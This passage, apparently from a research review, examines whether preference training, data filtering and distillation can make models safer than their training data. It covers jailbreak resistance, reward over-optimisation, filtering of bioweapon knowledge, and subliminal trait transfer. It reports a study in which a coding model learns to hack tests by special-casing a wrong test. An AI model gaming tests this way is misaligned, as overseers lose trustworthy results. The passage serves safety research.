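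An improvement in skill also doesn't prove that the preferences favoured correct answers. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of solutions to maths problems. Its accuracy rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when the preferred solution was correct and the rejected one wrong, and to 71.9% when both were wrong. It also rose when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one correct. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer.

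### Better skills, weaker safety

Geng and colleagues also ran six safety tests. Three measured how often a model refuses harmful requests, and three measured how well it resists *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its safety training. In the table, higher scores are better, and the second column shows how much better the preferred model resisted jailbreaks than the rejected one.

| Training pairs | Preferred model's lead | Average skill | Refusals | Jailbreak resistance |
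|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | +6.1 | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | +4.3 | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | −13.5 | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3's own data | – | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |

The pair that improved skills the most also reduced jailbreak resistance the most. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is because the larger Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, so the comparison favored the less resistant model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because training on the Llama pair also reduced resistance by 8 points, even though the larger Llama model is harder to jailbreak than the smaller one. The team suspects that the prompts, which all four datasets share, rarely bring out differences in safety.

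The three models trained on small models' responses were all still safer than the models that wrote those responses, but only because the Tülu model had started out much safer. A learner can therefore be safer than its training responses even when training on them has made it less safe, so a fair test must also measure the model's safety before training.

### How far training can move a model

Preference training usually aims to maximise the average reward minus β times the *KL divergence* from the reference model. This divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the trained model's own responses, and it grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The policy that achieves the best balance, as Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, write it, is

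π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses are unsafe, safe responses score 3 points higher than unsafe ones, and β is 1. Under the standard model of preferences, a gap of 3 means that raters choose the safe response 95% of the time. The unsafe share after training is

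0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × e³) = 0.2 / 16.27 ≈ 1.2%.

If the training responses came from the reference model, the trained model is far safer than those responses, although the reference model could already produce every safe response that the trained model gives.

The formula multiplies probabilities, so it adds little to the probability of a response that starts out very rare. If the only safe answer to a prompt has a probability of one in a million, the same gap of 3 raises it to about 20 in a million. Reducing β to 0.2 would raise it to 77%. But a lower β would also raise the probability of a rare harmful response just as much if the reward wrongly favoured it by the same amount.

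What training can achieve therefore depends on *response coverage*, which is how much probability the reference model already gives to the responses a safer model would use. As with the state-action coverage of robot data, theorists measure it by a ratio, in this case π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), where π is the target policy and π₀ is the reference model.

### Why fixed comparisons can be too little

DPO is an *offline* method, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Suppose a reference model gives a safe answer A and an unsafe answer B about equally often, and a third answer C so rarely that it never appears in the data. Raters prefer A to B 95% of the time. With β equal to 1, a model that gives A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time fits these preferences perfectly. A model that gives A 9.5% of the time, B 0.5% and C 90% fits them equally well, because the DPO formula uses only the ratio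 of A's probability to B's, and the data do not show whether C is harmless.

*Online* methods write new responses during training, score them with a reward model and use them to calculate the KL divergence from the reference model. A model that drifted towards C would start producing C and receive a large penalty. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO needs the reference model to cover every possible policy, whereas online training needs it to cover only policies within a limited KL divergence. Even this condition can be hard to meet, because a policy with a modest divergence may still produce some responses far more often than the reference model does.

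A real language model also changes its probabilities for responses that resemble the ones in the data. During DPO, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses often fall, so other responses must become more likely. Song and colleagues show that the probability may go to a response better than either if the model generalises well, or to a worse one if it generalises badly. They propose a hybrid method that adds unlabelled samples from the current model to DPO to control the divergence. It beat DPO at summarisation and general chat, but these were not safety tests.

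A developer can also collect new preference labels on the current model's responses in each round, which is called *on-policy* training. Suppose the model initially gives a safe response with a probability of 1%, the reward gap is 3, and β is 1. The first 1,000 samples contain about ten safe responses. Once training has moved the probability close to its target of 17%, the next 1,000 contain about 170, so the raters' comparisons become much more informative.

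Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that this improvement in coverage speeds up learning. Ignoring constants, a learner that samples only from the original model needs roughly C/ε² comparisons, where C measures how poor the coverage is and ε is the permitted error. On-policy training needs roughly C × log(1/ε). If ε is 0.01, on-policy training needs about 4.6 × C comparisons instead of 10,000 × C. The proof assumes accurate labels, a simple class of models and batches big enough for the learner to learn something in the first round.

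On-policy training can still miss very rare safe responses. If a safe answer has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of including it. Kim, Yun and colleagues cite proofs that, in the worst case, even an online learner needs roughly as many samples as the coverage ratio just to find such a response. They propose using a plan computed before training to choose some of the responses to compare. If a developer already knows the safe answer, it is simpler to write it out and train the model to copy it first.

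### Choosing the best of several responses

*Best-of-N* sampling improves responses without changing the model. The model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the best. If 80% of responses are safe and the judge always recognises a safe one, the chance of an unsafe result falls from 20% with one response to 0.16% with four.

Best-of-N also depends on coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) defines a model's *coverage profile* as the probability that a response drawn from the target policy is at least N times more likely under the target than under the model. It proves that this probability determines, up to constants, how far best-of-N falls short of the target with about N attempts. Suppose the target always gives one particular safe answer. The model gives that answer 10% of the time on 95 prompts out of 100, and one time in a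 million on the other five. With 100 attempts per prompt, the model will almost certainly find the safe answer on the 95 prompts and miss it on the other five. Even with 10,000 attempts, it would have only about a 1% chance on each of those five.

Training progress is usually measured by how well a model predicts text on average, which can hide this weakness. In Chen, Huang and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, average prediction kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse.

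The model can also be its own judge. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies *sharpening*, which shifts a model towards responses it already scores highly. In one version, the model writes 50 responses and keeps the one with the highest overall probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than choosing the most likely next word at each step. Training the model on the selected responses can make the gain permanent. Sharpening adds no outside information, so, like majority voting, it makes a model safer only where its most probable complete response is already safe.

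### When the reward model is wrong

Training and best-of-N both search for high-scoring responses, including those whose scores are mistaken. Suppose 79.9% of a model's responses are safe, 20% are unsafe in ways the judge recognises, and 0.1% are unsafe but get the highest scores. The table shows how often best-of-N would select an unsafe response.

| Number of responses | Unsafe result |
|---|---|
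| 1 | 20.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

More attempts help at first, but eventually the search mainly finds the judge's mistakes. In training, this effect is called *over-optimisation*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual KL penalty is too weak to stop a language model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Suppose a harmful response starts with a probability of one in a million and the reward model scores it 12 points too high. Raising its probability to 10% adds 1.2 to the average reward and about 1.06 to the KL divergence, so with a penalty weight β of 1, the change improves the training objective. The penalty is small because the KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. The paper's remedy, *chi-squared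 preference optimisation*, adds a penalty based on the ratio itself. In this example the average ratio is about 10,000, so the penalty would outweigh the mistaken reward.

The method changes one line of DPO and works as a form of pessimism, by penalising rare responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the trained model performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and is never much worse than the reference model. However, the penalty would also hold back a rare safe response that the reward model scored correctly. Their experiments used summarisation and did not test whether the method reduces harm.

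The guarantee also assumes that a single reward explains all the preferences. Raters may prefer a helpful answer to a cautious one, a cautious one to a polite one, and a polite one to a helpful one. No reward can rank these three answers consistently, so theorists look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that data covering only this policy cannot be enough to find it, because the learner also needs information about the competing responses. They give a version in which the model competes against itself, but this version requires broader coverage.

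On-policy training is another remedy, because raters can correct the reward model where training is exploiting it, but only if they recognise the harm.

### Harmful outputs before and after training

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave an early demonstration in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their model criticized and revised its own harmful responses, following a list of principles, and then learned to copy the revisions. In a second stage, a model used the principles to choose the less harmful of two new responses, and these choices supplied the reward for further training. Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than one trained on human labels.

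*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) used DPO to make a small Llama model resist jailbreaks that target particular groups of people. The preferred responses were refusals from a Gemini model, and the rejected ones were the Llama model's own harmful outputs. The training data left out every prompt about Native Americans, yet the model went from resisting 32% of attacks on that group to resisting 73%. For a type of jailbreak left out of training, the share rose from 6% to 39%. The resistance generalized to new cases, but the model did not become safer than the preferred responses, because those were already safe.

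In other work, the same method made a model worse. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tests whether models that handle images notice hazards in requests that have no harmful intent. One model scored 0.58 before preference training, but only 0.49 after training on one safety dataset and 0.30 after training on another. The paper suggests that the model's reasoning was already better than the reasoning in the labels, and that training pushed it back towards simple templates.

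Training can also appear to succeed without changing what a model writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the measure of how well the model separated preferred from rejected responses reached a perfect value, but the responses the model wrote did not change. Training the model to copy safe answers, which supplied the behaviour directly, did work.

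The source of the responses also matters. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with DPO on pairs built from the same 10,000 safety prompts, then tried to jailbreak each model with 100 harmful requests. The table averages their results over the six models.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own, highest score | Model's own, lowest score | 14.3% |
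| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22.2% |
| Human choice in the original data | Other response in the original data | 25.7% |
| Best from 6 similar-sized models | Worst from the same models | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53.8% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 54.8% |
| Human choice in the original data | Model's own | 56.5% |

Models trained on their own responses were the safest, and those trained on a stronger model's responses were among the least safe. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the source, because a reward model chose the pairs in some settings but not in others. But a reward model scored both the models' own responses and those pooled from 11 models, and all six models were safer when trained on their own. These results use GPT-4o's ratings of harm. When Wang and colleagues instead counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a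 successful attack, the pool did at least as well on every model.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to recognise a response's source instead of what makes it safe. When one response in each pair came from GPT-4o, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the others almost perfectly. Matching the responses' length, removing formatting or matching their relevance did not solve the problem, so they could not identify the cue.

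Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much such a cue can reveal. If one model always supplies the preferred response and another always supplies the rejected one, a learner that looks only at some feature of style can pick the preferred response with accuracy

1/2 + |p − q|/2,

where p and q are how often the two models use that feature. If the first uses bullet points in 90% of its responses and the second in 20%, the accuracy is 85%, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it. In their experiments, a fixed pair of models gave much smaller gains in skill than a varied pool with a judge, and made some models worse. Using nine models without a judge helped three of the four models they trained.

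The formula also accounts for Wang and colleagues' finding that a single source is safest, which may look like the opposite result. When both responses come from the same model, p and q start out equal, so style is of little use in predicting which response was preferred unless the judge favours it. The learner is then more likely to learn the difference the judge cares about.

### When raters make the same mistake

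As with cost labels, random errors in preference labels do limited damage. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels at random would make raters appear to choose the safe response 77% of the time instead of 95%. Training would then reduce the unsafe share to about 7% instead of 1.2%.

Errors that raters share are more dangerous. Suppose some unsafe medical advice sounds confident, and raters prefer it to the safe answer 60% of the time. With β equal to 1, the unsafe share rises from 20% to 27%. With β equal to 0.1, stronger training amplifies the raters' mild preference, and the unsafe share rises to about 94%.

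*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found evidence of this problem in clinical use. When raters compared models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, some of the most preferred models had high rates of safety-critical failure, and others with much better safety scores ranked considerably lower.

A developer can have raters judge safety separately from overall quality, against explicit criteria. Medical specialists may also notice dangers that ordinary raters miss. A cautious developer would keep β high where the labels are doubtful. Labelling by model size avoids human raters but also produces errors. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), among pairs where an automatic check of the final answers identified the better response, labelling by size was correct 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% on reasoning. Replacing raters with a language model helps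 only if the model does not share their mistake, and a model trained on human preferences may well share it.

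## When does filtering human data produce a safer learner?

Preference training corrects a model that has already learned from unsafe text. Developers can also *filter* the data by removing unsafe examples before training begins. Filtering adds information that the demonstrations lack, because a person or a program has to judge which ones are unsafe. The benefit to the learner depends on how many unsafe examples the filter misses and what safe examples it removes.

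### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose 2% of examples are unsafe, and a filter catches 90% of them but also discards 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 examples, it leaves 20 unsafe and 9,310 safe ones, so about 0.21% of what remains is unsafe. In general, if u is the original unsafe share, r the share of unsafe examples caught and f the share of safe examples discarded, the new unsafe share is

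u(1 − r) / (u(1 − r) + (1 − u)(1 − f)).

For single decisions, a learner that perfectly cloned the filtered data would act unsafely about a ninth as often as the demonstrators did on average. It would be safer than the safest demonstrator only if that demonstrator acted unsafely in more than 0.21% of decisions.

The filter also discards 490 safe examples to catch 180 unsafe ones. This ratio gets worse when unsafe examples are rarer. If only 0.1% of examples are unsafe, 98% of the examples the same filter discards are safe.

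Filtering can help in the treacherous states where a majority vote fails. If 60% of the demonstrators act unsafely in some state, the same filter cuts the unsafe share there to 13.6%, so the most common remaining action can be the safe one. But if every demonstrator acts unsafely in a state, every example that gets past the filter is unsafe, so the clone will still act unsafely there every time. A perfect filter would leave no examples of that state, and the learner would have to guess from similar states.

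These figures assume that the filter's misses are random. If a filter removes every crude threat but misses every threat written in technical language, the technical threats remain as common among technical documents as they were before filtering.

### Whole episodes or single steps?

An engineer filtering recorded behaviour must also choose how much to remove around each unsafe step. If an episode has 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, about 36% of episodes (0.95²⁰) have no unsafe steps. Keeping only those episodes discards 64% of the data to remove 5% of the steps. With 100 steps per episode, fewer than 1% of episodes would be kept. The loss is much smaller if the unsafe steps are concentrated in a few episodes.

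Removing every episode that contains an unsafe step also skews the data toward easy conditions. Suppose each drive has 20 steps. Half the drives are on dry roads, where each step has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and half are on ice, where the chance is 20%. About 82% of the dry drives have no unsafe steps, compared with only 1.2% of the icy ones, so the share of data from icy drives drops from half to about 1.4%. Removing only the unsafe steps would leave that share at about 45%.

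Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, tried both kinds of filter on simulated household tasks. Their simulator gives each object a health score that starts at 100 and falls when force, heat or liquid damages it. People steered a robot through five tasks, such as lifting an egg and pouring water near a laptop. The episode filter removed every recording in which any object's health fell below 95. The step filter removed only the steps that led to more than a set amount of damage within the next eight steps.

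Without filtering, the countertop-wiping policy always finished the job, but safely only 35% of the time. Both filters substantially raised the rate of safe completion across the five tasks, with little loss in overall completion.

The team then tested two policies on a real robot arm, running each one ten times on each of two tasks. The policy trained on filtered episodes behaved unsafely in 15% of trials, compared with 75% for an unfiltered one. Filtering may not explain all of this difference, because the unfiltered policy learned only from operators who had no damage display, while the filtered data also included recordings by operators who could see the health scores fall. Every filtered episode stayed within the damage limit, but the robot still caused some harm, so it was less safe than the demonstrations it had learned from.

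One possible reason is that either kind of filter can delete examples of recovery. Suppose a robot knocks a bottle, damages it slightly, and steadies it before it falls. An episode filter deletes the whole recording, including the rescue. A step filter can keep what happens after the damage, but it deletes good actions that come just before unavoidable damage. If a skidding driver brakes hard and still scrapes a barrier, the step filter deletes the braking, which was the best action available.

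A step filter can also keep the original mistake. If a robot puts a glass too close to the edge of a table and knocks it off 20 steps later, an eight-step window removes the knock and leaves the careless placement in the data. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of short windows. A longer window would catch the placement but also delete more harmless steps.

Collecting more varied safe runs may compensate for the examples of recovery that filtering removes. *DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate robot demonstrations by trial and error, and discarded runs that failed or involved too much force or contact. When the program kept to one narrow solution, policies trained on its runs worked quickly but had few examples to copy once they drifted off course. When the program had an incentive to find different solutions, the resulting policies succeeded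 in 62% of simulated attempts, compared with 40% for the best alternative source of data. These figures measure success at the task, not safety.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked most clearly where the danger lies in specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing knowledge related to biological weapons from a language model's training data would keep the model from learning it. They focused mainly on models that anyone can download and modify, because users can undo most safety training with a little *fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller dataset.

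Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a list that a language model had compiled from relevant scientific papers. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a second stage, in which a small model classified them by topic. Together, the stages used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of documents there, so the classifier let through nearly half of those the word list had flagged.

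The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The team then tested them on harmless questions about related biology, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the other options. They showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

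The filtered models also resisted learning the missing knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not give them this knowledge either, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

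O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps take little computing power, so an attacker's main obstacle is probably finding good data. The collection they used, along with related datasets and tests, cost its makers over $200,000.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they did well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. Training on false biology documents worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores.

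The models had not been trained as chatbots, and the questions measured factual recall. The results therefore show that filtering can remove knowledge, but not that it makes a model better behaved.

### Unsafe images from safe training data

A model can sometimes produce harmful output without being trained on anything like it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as those showing violence or nudity. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe images, and used an automatic judge to count the unsafe results.

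| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 25.5% |
| About 8 million | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% |

The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The 8-million-image set with 1.2% unsafe images and the 1-million-image set with 9.6% contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the model trained on the smaller set produced more unsafe output. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of every model's output was unsafe, so filtering helped only when someone was trying to get unsafe images. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality.

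Even when the training data contained no images that the original judge considered unsafe, 16.6% of the output was unsafe. Imperfect filtering explains only part of this. When the team removed every image that any of four judges considered unsafe, the rate fell only to 13.6%. When they replaced the computer-generated images with real photographs and other web images, and filtered these with the original judge, the rate was 23.1%.

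Friedrich and colleagues infer that the generator can combine safe parts into an unsafe whole. A model that has learned to draw knives, people and red liquid separately may be able to draw a stabbing. Trajectory stitching also recombines parts of the training data, but here the result is less safe instead of safer. Judging each image separately cannot prevent this. They did not test the explanation directly, for example by also removing images of knives.

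Some of the remaining risk may have come from the *text encoder*, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers. It had learned from other data, which the team did not filter. Replacing it with one designed to ignore unsafe concepts cut the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%.

Later training reduced the benefit of filtering. The team fine-tuned every model on a small set of attractive images that all four judges considered safe. The unsafe rate of the cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, a bigger increase than for the other models trained on about 8 million images. It was still safer than the model trained on 9.6% unsafe images, but the gap shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. The team suggests that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their images more realistic, which raised the measured unsafe rate.

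Harmless-looking data can weaken language models' safety as well. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, a model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more willing to comply with both. Toxicity filters miss the examples responsible because nothing in them is toxic. The DataShield method instead measures how far each example shifts the model's internal activity towards compliance, and removes those with the largest effect. Open-ended questions with long answers were the most likely to weaken safety.

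### Labelling and rewriting instead of deleting

An alternative to filtering is to keep harmful text but change what a model learns from it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. A language model rewrote moderately harmful documents to explain their context and risks. It turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those conversations into articles about ethics.

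The team also tried labelling harmful text by inserting a warning marker at random points in it, so that the model learned to predict the marker where text was harmful. When the trained model wrote a response, a search procedure compared several continuations and dropped the half most likely to lead to the marker.

All the models then had the same safety training, followed by fine-tuning on maths problems. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests after the fine-tuning. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one above.

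| Training data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Articles about ethics added | 20.0% |
| Warning markers and search added | about 8% |

Deleting all the harmful text made the final model slightly less safe, while rewriting and labelling it made the model much safer. Before any safety training, a model trained on ordinary web text complied with 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for one trained with the team's safety methods. Safety training reduced compliance to almost zero in both models, but the gap returned after the maths training. Adding the labels only during later fine-tuning was much less effective, with compliance of about 30%.

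The steps after the second row also add new text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of keeping harmful topics from that of adding good examples. The language model that wrote the new text is also a demonstrator. The learner may therefore be safer than the people who wrote the original web pages without being safer than the model that rewrote them.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examines when to introduce this material, and shares much of the same data and many of the same researchers. The models started on safe text only, with rewritten documents and refusals added after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. In one set of experiments, the models also received labelled harmful text.

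With ordinary sampling, the models that started training on the new material 20% or 60% of the way through were the safest before any fine-tuning, and the model that never received it was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 20% worked best. But when the search procedure used the warning markers, introducing them from the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what they meant.

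Models that were trained on the safety material from an earlier point also received more of it, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity alone cannot explain the results, because the models that received the most were not always the safest.

### The case for keeping some bad data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and deliberately added different amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. They then tried to make each model less toxic. One method was *steering*, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the activity away from toxicity as the model writes.

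The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

| Correction | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction not to be toxic | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Copying good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding the toxic text made the uncorrected model worse but made every correction more effective. Li and colleagues suggest that when a model sees few toxic examples, its representation of toxicity overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing it also disrupts other abilities, and that more examples make the representation more distinct. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity recognised toxic text slightly more accurately when the training data had included 4chan.

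The benefit had limits. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training text was toxic, and it rose again beyond that. Strong steering also damaged general text prediction more in the model trained on toxic text than in the clean one, though weak steering did little harm to either. Against jailbreaks, toxic training data made little difference without steering. With strong steering, it lowered the attacks' success rate from 46% to 38.5%, a difference of only 15 prompts out of 200.

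Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue against heavily filtering data for quality in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained models on a sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters predicted ordinary text best when they trained on the whole sample for long enough. Large models even benefited from documents whose words were in random order.

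Those filters removed material such as repetitive pages and text in other languages, and none was designed to remove dangerous content. Mohri and colleagues measured prediction and general ability, so a model could do well on their tests and still give dangerous advice. They also estimate that using all of a 240-trillion-token web collection would become the best choice only with an enormous amount of computation, about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

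### Which findings conflict?

Some of these results only appear to disagree. Li and colleagues and Friedrich and colleagues both found that more unsafe training data makes an uncorrected model worse. Toxic text helped only after correction. The case for unfiltered web text is also compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because that paper's filter targeted one subject and removed less than a tenth of the documents.

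Results conflict on whether training only on safe data makes a finished model safer. It reduced unsafe output from the image generator, but made Maini and colleagues' language model more likely to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed that filtered models from the *Safety Pretraining* project did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

Filtering may work better for dangerous knowledge than for bad conduct. Dangerous scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of it. Rudeness or willingness to help with a crime needs no special knowledge, and a model can learn it from many kinds of text. Removing the worst examples may also leave the model less able to recognise what it should refuse.

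The tests differ in a related way. In the biology and image experiments, a model passed if it could not produce the harmful content, so a model that lacked the relevant knowledge counted as safe. Maini and colleagues measured whether a model went along with a request, and a model can go along with a request it lacks the knowledge to carry out.

The image results partly support this explanation. Filtering had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, which require a model to know what particular things look like. It had no clear effect on hate or self-harm, where the danger depends more on context. But none of these studies filtered the same model's data separately for dangerous knowledge and for bad conduct, which would test the explanation more directly.

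If the explanation is right, the best treatment depends on the hazard. Maini and colleagues' rewriting deliberately preserves the facts in a document. This is useful for teaching a model about lynching without teaching it racism, but rewriting instructions for making a pathogen more infectious would leave the dangerous information in place. A developer could delete the pathogen instructions and rewrite or label the documents about lynching.

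## Can filtered output from an unsafe model train a safer one?

Developers can filter a model's output the same way they filter human data. They sample responses from an imperfect model (the teacher), keep those that a judge rates as safe, and train a student model on them. If the student learns only what the responses contain, it should be about as safe as the filtered data, and so safer than the teacher. But a student can also learn traits that a filter cannot detect in the text.

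### Keeping only the good answers

As in best-of-N sampling, a developer can generate many responses to each prompt and keep a safe one. Even then, prompts that the teacher nearly always handles badly tend to drop out of the data, so the student gets little guidance on them.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried this approach with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave it coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which they counted as a hack. The model hacked 28% of the time when the prompt encouraged it to pass the tests at any cost. The team sampled ten solutions per problem, discarded the hacks and inspected the rest by hand, which left 146 honest solutions. The model hacked less often after training on these with the same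 prompt.

The result reversed when the team removed the prompt from the training examples. Every solution in those examples was still honest, but the model hacked more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. In one, the model was writing a function to find the smallest of three numbers. Its reasoning identified an incorrect test and considered adding a special case, but it then wrote the correct function. The filter kept this example because the final answer was honest, but training also reinforced the reasoning. Without the prompt that explained this reasoning, the model learned to reason about gaming tests without being asked.

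Suppose a model considers hacking on 10% of problems and goes through with it on half of those, for a hack rate of 5%. If training makes it consider hacking on 40% of problems but go through with it on only 25% of those, the rate doubles to 10%. Now suppose a model already considers hacking on 90% of problems and goes through with it on 80% of those, for a rate of 72%. If training lowers only the share it goes through with, to 25%, the rate falls to about 23%. This fits the results when the team trained other models on the same solutions without the prompt. GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training, hacked less. All of them hacked more than they did after training with the prompt. The team did not train a model on the solutions alone, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning was responsible.

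### One capable teacher and one safe teacher

Training a model on responses written with a good prompt, but with that prompt removed, can also make the model safer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company made safety examples for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. A model received the company's safety policy and wrote several responses to each request. A judge discarded those that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and another model rewrote the reasoning so that it didn't recite the policy. Reflection then trained Beam on these examples without the policy in the prompt, so that it would learn to apply the principles without being given them.

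These examples helped to train one of Beam's two teachers, which specialised in safety and conversation. The other specialised in coding, reasoning and using software tools. To combine them, Reflection had a student write its own responses while a teacher gave the probability of every next token. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The safety teacher supervised all the safety prompts, and the other teacher supervised all the coding and mathematics. On some other tasks, such as following instructions, each supervised about half of the responses.

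The student kept most of both teachers' abilities. It solved 81.1% of the problems on one standard programming test, compared with 80.6% for the capable teacher. During this stage, its success at refusing or redirecting harmful requests fell by a relative 4.4%, while its compliance with harmless requests rose by 9.9%. The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. If the percentage changes are relative to the safety teacher's scores, that teacher managed about 93% and 74%, so the student was somewhat less safe but also less likely to refuse harmless requests. Showing that the student improved on an unsafe teacher would require comparing its safety with the capable teacher's.

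Dividing the work by topic could also leave gaps where topics meet. Reflection tested whether superficial cues determined which teacher the student acted like. It found no significant loss of reasoning ability when it put hard problems into conversational prompts, but the student sometimes needed strong cues to behave in the safety teacher's style. A harmful request that looks like a programming task might therefore get a less cautious response, though this test measured reasoning, not safety.

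### A preference hidden in numbers

In the coding experiment, a careful reader could have noticed the suspicious reasoning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that appear to have nothing to do with it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment, which has five steps:

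1. Give a model a trait, for example with a prompt that tells it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. Remove any response that refers to the trait.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the prompt.
5. Ask this student about its favourite animal.

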